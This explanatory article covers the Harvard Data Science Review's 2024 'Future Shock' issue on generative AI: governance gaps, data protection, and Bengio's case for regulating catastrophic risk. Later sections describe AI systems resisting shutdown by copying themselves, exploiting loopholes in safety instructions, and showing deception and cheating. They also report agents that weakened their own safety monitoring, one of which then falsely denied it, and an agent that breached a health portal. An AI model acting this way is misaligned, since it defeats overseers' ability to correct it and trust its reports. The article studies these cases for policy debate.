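# "Future Shock": the Harvard Data Science Review's 2024 special issue on generative AI

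## Who made the special issue, what it contains and how it was received

The quarterly *Harvard Data Science Review* (HDSR) published "Future Shock: Grappling With the Generative AI Revolution" in 2024 as its Special Issue 5. It covers generative AI, which refers to AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content after training on large collections of examples. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Computer scientists Francine Berman and Ralf Herbrich edited the issue with David Leslie, a professor of ethics. The title comes from the American writer Alvin Toffler, who used "future shock" for the disorientation people suffer when change comes faster than they can adapt.

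### The journal and its editors

HDSR began in July 2019 as a project of the Harvard Data Science Initiative, with the statistician Xiao-Li Meng as founding editor. Meng still edits it, MIT Press publishes it, and anyone can read it for free. In its announcement, *New Harvard Data Science Review*, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described it as a cross between a research journal, an educational publication and a popular magazine, for the general public as well as academics and professionals. In 2021 the Association of American Publishers gave it a prize for best new journal in science, technology and medicine.

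Under the early rules set out in *Mission and Scope*, the Harvard Data Science Review would print research articles alongside discussion papers, interviews, tutorials, columns and letters, and would take submissions by invitation only, after a screening. Because its rules on form were so loose, a revised piece of Senate testimony could appear in the same issue as academic essays.

By 2023 unsolicited manuscripts were arriving too, but the editors still had to seek out most of their material. In the Harvard Data Science Initiative's annual report for 2022–2023, the Harvard Data Science Review team attributed more than 60% of its submissions to what it called "active content building". The team had largely suspended that work in 2022. A comparison with the journal's first three years showed how much depended on it, and the boards resumed it, planning special issues on generative AI, climate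 change, data privacy and other subjects. The Future Shock issue therefore probably reflects whom the editors wanted to hear from, and it is a poor guide to how common any of its views were among researchers.

The guest editors worked in three countries. Berman was a professor of computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and directed public interest technology at Amherst. Herbrich ran the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computing institute in Potsdam, Germany, and was its professor of artificial intelligence and sustainability. Leslie directed research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and was a professor at Queen Mary University of London. The Harvard Data Science Review listed these posts in its podcast *Future Shock* (2024). None was in economics or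 law, although the editors' questions extended to both.

### Toffler's idea and the editors' questions

Toffler coined the term "future shock" in 1965 and made it the title of a book in 1970. Jefferson Public Radio, in *"Future Shock" Revisited*, quotes him defining it as the stress and disorientation that come from "too much change in too short a time". Toffler also warned that people faced a "massive adaptational breakdown" unless they learned to control the rate of change in their own affairs and in society at large.

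A change that is welcome in itself can still cause future shock if it happens faster than people can adjust. Slowing the change would reduce the shock, and so would helping people and institutions adapt faster. Toffler's warning leaned towards slowing it. He defined future shock as something individuals feel. Institutions don't have feelings, so writers who apply the term to them mean something more like a lag, in which rules and habits take years to change while the technology takes months. The comparison is reasonable, but evidence of such a lag has to come from laws, budgets and enforcement rather than from Toffler's psychology.

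In December 2023 the editors turned the idea into four questions, which UMass Amherst published in *Future Shock*, an announcement of a webinar:

- How far do recent advances in generative AI expose society to the dangers of future shock?
- How far does the accelerating pace put new, and perhaps unsustainable, pressure on the norms of research, teaching, scholarship and academic publishing?
- How is the "hasty industrialization" of the technology affecting social, cultural, economic, political and legal institutions?
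- How can policymakers, regulators, civil society organisations and the public respond quickly and effectively to its "far-reaching risks"?

The first question is open, but the last two are less so, because calling an industrialization hasty already judges it. A talk at the University of Minnesota, whose speaker borrowed the title of the then forthcoming issue, was more hesitant. According to its abstract, people were still debating whether generative AI amounted to a future shock. The speaker asked more narrowly whether generative AI is intelligent to some degree, how to protect confidential data, and what individual privacy means once such systems exist. The speaker called for answers that combined philosophy, law and statistics.

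### The technology in 2023

Much of the argument in 2023 was about large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write and follow instructions. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model passages from a vast collection of writing, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good replies, which makes it usable as a chatbot.

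A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model on which developers build many different applications. Many LLMs are foundation models, and so are some image generators. The same LLM may underlie a chatbot, a programming assistant and a tool for summarising contracts, so a fault in it can appear in all three. This is one reason writers on regulation care about the term.

*Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (Ross, 2024), a set of slides for a general audience, treats LLMs as a part of generative AI, and generative AI as a part of AI. This scheme is useful but slightly too simple. Ross defines LLMs as systems that analyse or generate language, which would include a model that only sorts complaints into categories, even though such a model generates nothing new in the ordinary sense.

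Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told US senators that the most advanced model of 2019, GPT-2, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, he said, similar but larger systems could write software and advise on intellectual topics. His comparison covers only two points in time and doesn't measure how widely people used the systems, but it does explain why a term about the speed of change appealed to the editors.

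Public debate had meanwhile split between predictions of utopia and of human extinction. In a 2023 article, *If art is how we express our humanity, where does AI fit in?*, Zach Winn complained that speculation about where AI was heading could drown out discussion of how to handle the tools already in use. The special issue covers both AI's future and the handling of current tools, and the difference between these concerns recurs throughout its policy essays.

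### From webinar to publication

In the webinar, held on 14 December 2023 in collaboration with Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, Meng spoke with the three guest editors for an hour. The organisers expected the special issue to follow in January 2024, and the description of the recording in *Future Shock* (Meng and Berman, 2024) still gives that date. The description, dated January, also includes a caution to viewers that the discussion reflects AI and AI scholarship at the time of the event.

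Leslie and Meng's editorial, *Future Shock*, is dated May 2024, four months later than the planned January date. On 31 May HDSR released a podcast episode on the issue, made from the December webinar, so the conversation was already more than five months old. On 20 June Queen Mary University of London launched the Policy Forum, the issue's policy section.

The issue was published in 2024, but a good part of its thinking dates from 2023, which matters for anyone who wants to test the essays against later events.

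### What the issue contains

Leslie and Meng, but not Berman or Herbrich, signed the editorial, which has the same title as the issue. Leslie also wrote an essay with Antonella Maia Perini on the failures of AI governance, *Future Shock: Generative AI and the International AI Policy and Governance Crisis* (2024), which HDSR published in the same month. Leslie therefore contributed more than the other two guest editors to the issue's argument about policy.

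The other major piece on policy is *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2024). Bengio explains in the abstract that the essay is a revised transcription of his July 2023 testimony on the oversight of AI before the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (Bengio, 2023). He was addressing legislators who could pass laws and fund research, so the essay ends with recommendations to governments.

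HDSR published many pieces on AI in 2024, including work on employment, education, science and financial advice, and not all of them belong to Special Issue 5. For example, *Amid Advancement, Apprehension, and Ambivalence* (Berman, Banks and colleagues, 2024) is a panel discussion that Berman moderated between the statistician David Banks, the computer scientist Michael Jordan, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli and the legal scholar Martha Minow. It appeared in September in a regular issue, volume 6, number 3, though its subject and moderator would have suited the special issue. The same regular issue includes Meng's *From COVID-19 to GPT-4o* (2024), an August editorial on the journal's first five years.

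It is harder to tell whether Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross's essay on financial advice, *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (2024), belongs to the special issue. It dates from August, three months after the special issue's editorial and the same month as Meng's piece in the regular issue, but the date alone isn't conclusive.

### Reception

Little was written about the issue as a whole. Most of the attention it received came from events arranged by its editors and their institutions. The webinar and the podcast were both HDSR's and used the same conversation. Leslie led the June launch at his university.

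Queen Mary University of London gave the fullest account of that launch. The organisers asked the speakers Toffler's question, whether the "meteoric rise" of generative AI had set off a society-wide struggle to adapt. In answer to the audience, panellists called for international cooperation, investment in AI safety research and regulation that puts the public good first. Leslie singled out dual use, the possibility that people turn a technology built for peaceful purposes into a weapon, as needing immediate attention. Leslie and colleagues from the Alan Turing Institute also presented the most practical work of the day, their own interactive platform and workbooks to help public bodies use AI responsibly.

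The panellists called for much the same things Bengio had asked of the Senate eleven months earlier: national regulation, international agreements and public money for safety research. This is weak evidence that the essay influenced them, because many people were asking for the same things by mid-2024. The university's report is also publicity for its own event and mentions no disagreement among the panellists.

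Some of the attention went to individual essays. HDSR held a free public conference, *AI and Data Science*, which gave an hour to the question behind Leslie and Perini's essay. Lo spoke on financial advice at the end of the same day. Ross also gave a talk in June 2024, before the financial essay came out, and an Australian research centre on population ageing has put the slides online. Bengio's essay is listed in the publications catalogue of Obvia, a Quebec-based observatory on the social effects of AI. The listing helps readers find the essay but does not show that a government acted on it.

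The journal's general standing also doesn't help much in judging the issue's influence. HDSR had an impact factor of 2.5 for 2024, meaning its articles from 2022 and 2023 drew an average of about 2.5 citations each that year. The special issue came out too late to count towards that figure.

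## The argument that AI governance was already failing

Companies, universities, governments and civil society groups had spent years writing standards and policies for AI before ChatGPT appeared. Leslie and Perini ask why governments were still unprepared for it. In their account, generative AI caused an international AI policy crisis, in which the public grew more worried about how hastily companies were spreading the technology and governments had no effective rules for responding. Leslie and Perini attribute this partly to weaknesses in government that predated ChatGPT and partly to new risks created by the technology's scale.

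### What governments lacked

Many countries already had data protection and intellectual property laws when developers began copying text and images from the web to train their models. Leslie and Perini cite both as examples of laws with widespread enforcement gaps. Any remedy that relies on new laws would achieve little in a country that doesn't enforce its existing ones.

Argentina has such a gap. According to JURIST's *Why Argentina's Pioneering Privacy Law Is Now Playing Defense Against AI* (2025), the country had extended some transparency and due process to algorithmic decisions without any AI-specific law. In practice, its data protection authority, the AAIP, has offered guidance more than it has imposed sanctions.

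Regulators also lacked the capacity to deal with AI, which requires staff who can examine a model and question a developer's account of it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, attributes weak enforcement of data protection law to a lack of resources and expertise, and warns that the same could happen with LLMs. The enforcement gap is therefore partly a result of the shortage of expertise, and more money could ease both.

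Money would do less to fix what Leslie and Perini call "democratic deficits" in standard-setting. A technical standard might specify how a developer tests a system for bias or which records it keeps. Committees at private standards bodies write many of these standards, and taking part requires time, money and technical training. A large company can pay an employee to attend for years, but few patients' groups or trade unions can afford to. This matters most when a law relies on the standards. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a company that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover.

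Leslie and Perini's last charge is that companies evade regulation. They engage in ethics washing when they advertise principles or ethics boards to look responsible and fend off regulation. In state-enabled deregulation, governments help them by loosening rules or declining to make any. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) extends the charge to technical work. It describes how companies can use encryption or synthetic data to place their data handling outside existing rules, and how safety evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

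The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* offers an American case. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, signed agreements on research and testing with OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Meanwhile, much of the tech industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements only on the largest companies' most advanced models. The governor vetoed it that September. The contrast fits the charge of ethics washing but doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may value safety testing and still think a particular bill is badly drafted.

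### How scaling added new risks

Better enforcement might not have been enough, because the technology was also changing in scale. Leslie and Perini distinguish two kinds of scaling. Model scaling means increasing a model's training data, size and computing power, while industrial scaling is the rapid commercial spread of foundation models and generative AI through society.

Making models larger creates risks within the models themselves. Training datasets have grown too large for anyone to read, so even the developer can't be sure whose personal details or copyrighted work they contain. The models are complex and hard to explain, and some gain abilities nobody planned. Laws that require a company to account for its data or state its product's purpose are hard to apply to such systems. Computing costs also rise steeply, which keeps most universities and public bodies from building comparable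 models.

Industrial scaling exposes more people to those risks. Once a company builds an LLM into a search engine or an office program, a fault in the model can affect people who never chose to use it. Leslie and Perini warn of misuse and of failures that cascade from one system to another. A regulator responsible for a single sector, such as banking, may see only the part of such a failure that occurs in that sector.

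A few technology companies largely controlled the data, computing power and skills that both kinds of scaling required. Leslie and Perini argue that this gave the companies disproportionate influence over the direction and pace of development, and that commercial aims led them to hurry. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* explains that this concentration tends to reinforce itself because Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by amassing data and computing infrastructure, and larger models require more of both. Competition law offers limited help because authorities usually intervene against mergers or abuses of market power, and merely outspending rivals on chips is neither.

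Leslie and Perini also worked on *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna et al., 2024), a literature review that sorts the risks and harms discussed in 167 papers into 14 categories. Following citations turned up 64 of the papers and searching databases turned up 114, with 11 found both ways. A substantial share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, while far fewer concentrated on lock-in, opacity or people's overdependence on the systems.

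The review supports the claim that researchers saw many different dangers, but it doesn't measure how often any of them caused harm. It covered only work in English, many of the papers were preprints, and the database search ended in July 2023. It covers lock-in only thinly, so it lends little support to the argument about concentrated power, which has to rest on evidence about markets. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025) points to later research that identifies centralisation as a consequence of scaling, along with environmental damage and poor data quality.

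### Erasing a person from a trained model

Data protection is a more exact test of whether old law can cope with the new technology. Garrido (2024), in *Data Protection and Generative AI*, addressed this question in HDSR in May 2024, very probably for the special issue. What appears to be an earlier version, *Data protection and generative ai*, came from GobLab, a group at the school of government of Adolfo Ibáñez University in Santiago, Chile. It starts from the premise that data protection law, where it is in force, covers generative AI systems that process personal data. The difficulty is in applying that law to how developers make the systems and how people use them.

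The Global Privacy Assembly (2024), an international forum of data protection authorities, agrees that existing privacy laws cover generative AI, even while countries write new laws for it. The dispute is over what compliance would involve.

A good example is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. It allows people to have their personal data deleted without undue delay. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, explains why this is hard to do with a trained model.

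Suppose a woman learns that a developer trained its model on an old news article about her. The developer can delete the article from its training collection. But training has already used the article, along with a vast number of other documents, to make small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, and no single number is a record about her that an engineer could remove. The model may still repeat a passage it has memorised, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the training data from the model's output.

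European authorities have disagreed on whether such a model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it does not, because the numbers don't correspond in any meaningful way to information about identifiable people. On that view the law still covers what users type in and what the model produces. In December the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, held that a model can contain personal data and that authorities must judge case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risk that someone could extract the data, or that the model would disclose it in answer to a query, is negligible.

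If the woman's data is in the model, the developer could train a new model without the article, but that is extremely expensive. It could also try machine unlearning, which uses techniques for removing the influence of particular data. Either way, it first has to find everything about her in an enormous collection. G'sell doubts that either method would clearly satisfy the GDPR.

Developers can instead block a model from producing certain statements, but this has drawbacks too. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and one man complained that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that the only effective fix was to block all personal data about him, which would unjustifiably restrict free expression because he was a public figure.

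The EDPB's view fits the technology better than Hamburg's, because models sometimes repeat their training text. But it leaves developers unsure of their duties until an authority has examined their particular model. The law on this point is still as inconclusive as Garrido's title suggested.

### Who sets the direction

Leslie and Perini's account of what governments lacked suggests fairly ordinary remedies: enforcing existing law, paying for expert regulators, opening up standard-setting and replacing voluntary promises with binding rules. These would do little to reduce a few companies' control over data and computing power. Leslie and 16 co-authors went further in another HDSR essay, which may or may not belong to the special issue.

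*Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, begins with two international initiatives of 2023, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process. Officials spoke of a turning point for humanity, then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and national safety institutes with few powers. Leslie and colleagues see a mismatch between the language and the results, and ask who sets the agenda for "frontier AI" and who stands to gain from it.

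The history of the term gives some reason to take their question seriously. According to an article in Lawfare, a white paper in July 2023 introduced the term "frontier" models for highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety. People from industry helped write the paper, and within months governments were using the term at summits. But academics and think tanks also took part, so this is evidence of industry's influence rather than its control. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the perceived threat to humanity led the UK to change its approach to governing AI.

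Leslie and colleagues propose treating AI as a "global public utility" under democratic control, with communities helping to decide what developers should build. A regulator usually has legal power over utilities such as water companies. No international body has such power over American and Chinese AI companies, and creating one would need the consent of the governments that benefit most from the current arrangement.

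Appeals to the public interest don't settle the matter either. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* observes that the phrase appears both in government policy and in the mission statements of leading developers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace, but this falls well short of accepting public control of the company's data centres. Breaking up the industry would have a different drawback. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) warns that decentralising AI may make enforcement harder, presumably because authorities would have many more developers to watch.

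### Regulation since 2024

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, provides some of what Leslie and Perini found missing. G'sell describes an AI Office within the European Commission, a panel of independent scientists to advise on general-purpose models, and a forum that includes civil society as well as industry. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. G'sell thinks the new bodies should help standards keep up with the technology but is unsure how effective they will be.

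The EU then postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties, which apply to high-risk systems such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing a delay was that the technical standards were late. The postponement fits Leslie and Perini's charge of state-enabled deregulation, but it fits equally well with the view that the EU legislated before anyone knew how to apply the rules. The same amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, so lawmakers could still act quickly against a narrow and obvious harm.

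The United States has relied on promises. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Fixed dates and outside auditors make this arrangement firmer than a statement of principles, but it is still the kind of instrument that Leslie and colleagues found inadequate in 2023.

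Enforcement on training data has been uneven. Since 2023 Italy's data protection authority has temporarily restricted ChatGPT, ordered the suspension of the companion chatbot Replika and blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Ruschemeier also notes, in *Generative AI and Data Protection*, a European Data Protection Board task force on ChatGPT and several American privacy lawsuits against Google and OpenAI. G'sell objects that measures like Italy's apply in only one member state and can cut people and businesses off from advanced technology.

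The GDPR delayed Meta's training on Europeans' public posts and made the company justify it, but did not stop it. Meta suspended its plans in June 2024, after the Irish authority objected. That December the EDPB accepted that developers may rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, if the processing is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh the developer's aim. Meta soon announced that it would go ahead with adults' posts.

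Copyright holders have won more money through the courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over pirated copies of their books. Existing law therefore applies to the training of models, but it is often enforced years later, and sometimes only because private parties can afford to sue.

### The case for regulating less, or later

Critics of early regulation draw a different lesson from the same record. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, presents "a defense of doing less", arguing that people forecast technology badly, so a law written early is likely to address the wrong problems. It argues that such a law also has hidden harms, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage. The article recommends leaving most of the work to judges, who can apply the general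 tools of the common law to new disputes one at a time.

This reply is a strong answer to part of Leslie and Perini's case. Their evidence that authorities failed to enforce existing laws gives no reason to expect the same authorities to enforce new ones. The AI Act's history also supports the critics. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add provisions for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

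The GDPR supports their argument less well. G'sell treats it as a warning against broad laws that soon become obsolete, but it is a general law that wasn't written for any one technology. If its broad principles fit AI poorly, general principles of common law might too. Judges can adjust those principles case by case, but only when someone sues, and usually after the harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the opacity of general-purpose AI makes it hard to establish who is legally liable. Most of continental Europe and Latin America, including Garrido's Chile, also doesn't have a common-law system.

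Waiting to regulate is also risky. The same report warns that gaps in regulation are very hard to fill later in such a fast-moving market, because a fix may be out of date by the time it takes effect. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) recommends rules that officials and companies keep revising as they learn. It concedes that this could lead to weak oversight, uncertainty and regulatory capture. If Leslie and Perini are right about who holds the expertise, capture is the most serious of these risks, because regulators would need technical advice each time they revised the rules, and much of it would come from the companies they regulate.

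## Bengio's case for government action against catastrophic risks

Yoshua Bengio wants governments to act before advanced AI causes a disaster, because some disasters would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Critics of early regulation would rather wait for real disputes to reach the courts. Bengio's essay for the special issue began as testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The other witnesses were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

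Bengio (2023) set out the argument at length in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. The essay's abstract keeps the main recommendations but changes the emphasis. In the testimony, Bengio asked for research into "countermeasures" against rogue AI. In the abstract, he specifies aligned AI systems that can protect people from bad actors and from uncontrolled AI. He also combines elements of several proposals in the testimony into a single demand for strong democratic control of powerful AI, whether companies or governments hold it.

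### Why Bengio expects danger

Bengio used to think human-level AI, meaning systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, was between a few decades and a century away. By July 2023 he had cut this to between a few years and a couple of decades. He told the senators that training with far more data and computing power had improved results much more than he and many other experts expected, though the methods behind ChatGPT were not revolutionary. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, had also shortened their estimates. Hinton thought researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought models still lacked something in reasoning.

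Bengio doubts that progress would stop at the human level. Software can learn from many sources at once across connected computers, and anyone who has a copy can make more.

The low end of Bengio's estimate matters most, because laws and treaties take years to establish. In comments to a US government advisory committee, he estimated that direct threats from misuse were one to three years away. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a powerful system, might come in as little as five years, "with great uncertainty". Five years from the testimony is July 2028, so nobody can yet say whether the earliest date was too pessimistic.

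Bengio treats an AI system's competence and its goals as separate matters, and a capable system is dangerous only if it pursues something harmful. An operator can replace a harmless goal with a malicious one by changing the instructions. Even a well-meaning operator has trouble specifying a goal, just as companies have trouble writing contracts. No contract covers every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. The equivalent in AI is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio's present-day examples are a chatbot that insults a user and a vision system that recognises Black people's faces poorly.

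Bengio gives a more formal version of this argument in a later blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Suppose developers give a system a main goal, G, and a safety instruction, S, in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve G under every reasonable reading of S, all goes well. But if the two conflict, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find a reading of S that fits the words but not the intention. A more capable system would make the problem worse because it would be better at finding such loopholes.

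The testimony describes several ways AI could cause serious harm. People could use it to design weapons or run disinformation campaigns with less skill than they needed before. A faulty tool could also do great damage by accident, for instance if officers in a nuclear crisis trusted its mistaken recommendation.

Loss of control could be intentional or unintentional. Someone might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself, or the system might acquire that goal as a means to another, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain that philosophers call such aims instrumental goals. These aims, which also include gathering resources, are useful for almost any final goal. By this argument, a system could resist being shut down without any feelings about its own survival.

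### Four factors governments can influence

Bengio asked the senators to imagine a system with superhuman skill in programming and cybersecurity, an internet connection and a bank account. It might copy itself onto other computers to make itself hard to shut down, earn money by fraud or trading, and pay people to do what it could not. He asked whether anyone could guarantee that this was impossible, without trying to show that it would happen.

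Harm on that scale would require several conditions, and Bengio groups them into four factors that public policy can influence.

| Factor | In the scenario | Measures Bengio suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may run the system, and under what rules | Licences for companies and people, as for airline pilots |
| Misalignment | Whether the system pursues goals its operators never intended | Independent audits, and bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
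| Raw intellectual power | How well the system can plan a break-in or a fraud | Registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Scope of actions | The internet connection and the bank account | Limits on tools and connections, and checks on who owns online accounts |

The scheme is useful because a government can reduce the danger without first solving misalignment. But the factors are not independent. A very capable system might persuade someone to give it more access, or break into computers it was never meant to use, so limits on scope would be least reliable for the most capable systems, which need them most.

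### The recommendations

Bengio wants binding national regulation because a company can profit from a risky system while everyone else bears much of the risk. He compares this with fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide. Developers would have to document their safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards, and submit to independent audits. Criminal law would restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He wants closer scrutiny than the pharmaceutical, transport or nuclear industries receive. Because the technology changes quickly, the law would state broad objectives and leave regulators to update the details. He took this approach from a Canadian bill that later lapsed.

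One country's rules would not protect it from a computer virus or a pathogen released in another. Bengio therefore proposes a treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Countries would enforce minimum standards at home and use trade barriers to pressure others. In his blog post, he admits that software is easy to change and hide, which makes compliance hard to check. He suggests controlling the advanced chips used for training, since very few companies make them, but this could fail if someone found a way to train models far more cheaply.

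Bengio wants governments to fund safety research because, he claims, no advanced AI system in 2023 could be shown to be safe against loss of control. Companies had invested heavily in capabilities and comparatively little in studying the risks. He wants the research to be open, so that it can inform regulation and safety practice everywhere, and compares the necessary spending to that on the space programme. Hersey (2025), in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*, reports that Bengio was still making the same request of governments more than two years later.

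Bengio also wants research on defences, because some people would break the rules anyway. Some of this research would be classified, presumably because publishing a defence would help attackers get round it. He proposes a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries, ideally non-profit and independent of governments, under multilateral oversight. A network would be harder to disable or capture than one large centre, and its members could try different lines of research.

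Democratic control is necessary because even an obedient system can be dangerous. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, points out that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent system could exploit its abilities. Even a complete technical solution to misalignment would not settle who sets those goals.

### Agreement with the critics of corporate power

Leslie and Perini's account of failing governance and the "Frontier AI" essay both put present harms and corporate power first. Leslie and colleagues write that questions about who controls AI "cut much deeper" than questions about unforeseen capabilities or pre-release safety testing, which dominated the UK's 2023 summit.

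Bengio accepts much of Leslie and colleagues' case. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists discrimination and the concentration of expertise, power and capital among the harms he had already written about. In an interview with Obsolete, a publication on AI, he called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one. Like Leslie and colleagues, he thinks voluntary commitments are not enough and does not trust companies to put the public first.

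They disagree about whether better ownership would solve the problem. Each side's main remedy would leave in place a danger that the other has identified. A public utility under democratic control could still build a system it was unable to stop, and a company could build a perfectly obedient system and use it to dominate a market or an election.

### How likely is loss of control?

Bengio relies partly on surveys of researchers. In one, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. His 2024 paper on security cites a survey of machine learning authors in which the share who put the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. These figures show that the worry is common in the field, but they are poor evidence of the probability itself, since knowing how to build models does not make someone good at forecasting their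 effects on society. Bengio concedes that the surveys alone aren't enough to decide policy, and compares them to economists' long-term predictions.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, considers the extinction scenario "very unlikely and speculative". Swoboda and colleagues quote her as doubting that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Bengio replies that nobody has shown how to ensure that it would care, and that a 5% chance of catastrophe is far too high to ignore. Much of this dispute is about whether developers should need strong evidence of safety before building such systems, as Bengio argues, or whether governments should first need strong evidence of danger to restrict them, as his critics argue.

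Evidence of danger has grown since the essay appeared. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports on the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Bengio led and to which 100 experts contributed. He said that some concerns had been purely theoretical until that year, but that some of the most advanced models now showed early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. Such behaviour would make safety tests harder to trust, though it doesn't establish that any model has a lasting aim of its own.

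OpenAI's disclosures come from real use as well as from tests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and another at RubyGems, a repository of software packages. It also covers the breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer, was responsible for the breach, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

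Two later cases come closer to Bengio's argument about loopholes. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The cases support Bengio's claim that a system can pursue a task in ways its operators would forbid. The delay in Australia also bears out his complaint that governments depend too much on what companies choose to tell them. None of the cases amounts to loss of control in his sense, because people could still investigate the agents and stop them. Nor do they show a system trying to preserve itself rather than just removing an obstacle to its task. That distinction hardly matters, though, for his proposal to limit what agents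 may do.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics also argue that warnings of extinction harm public debate. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, these warnings attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate policy discussions and focus politicians on future systems, so bias, misinformation and privacy violations get less attention.

Swoboda and colleagues find the causal links weak. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.)

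Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

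The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely throughout. One result in the second experiment supported the critics, in that people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants.

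This is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both concerns at once. But the critics' complaint is mainly about governments, and an online survey using a few headlines can't show how ministers divide budgets or set summit agendas. Cheung found that the perceived threat to humanity changed the UK's approach, which suggests that officials do respond to it.

To the objection that catastrophic risks distract from AI's present harms, Bengio answers that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. He adds that people concerned with either problem want public oversight of AI, so their dispute mostly helps companies that oppose it. This argument is persuasive when one measure, such as an independent audit, can address both problems. It is less persuasive when a regulator has only a few technical staff, who may not be able to examine a hiring tool and a model's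 ability to help make weapons at the same time.

### Who would control the defences?

Bengio's plan for secret research is hard to reconcile with his demand for democratic control, because voters and journalists can't scrutinise work they are not allowed to see. A laboratory that built an AI system strong enough to defeat rogue systems would also have a powerful weapon. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* describes investment in AI as being about "hoarding power for the few", and money for secure laboratories could easily go to the companies that already have the chips and staff.

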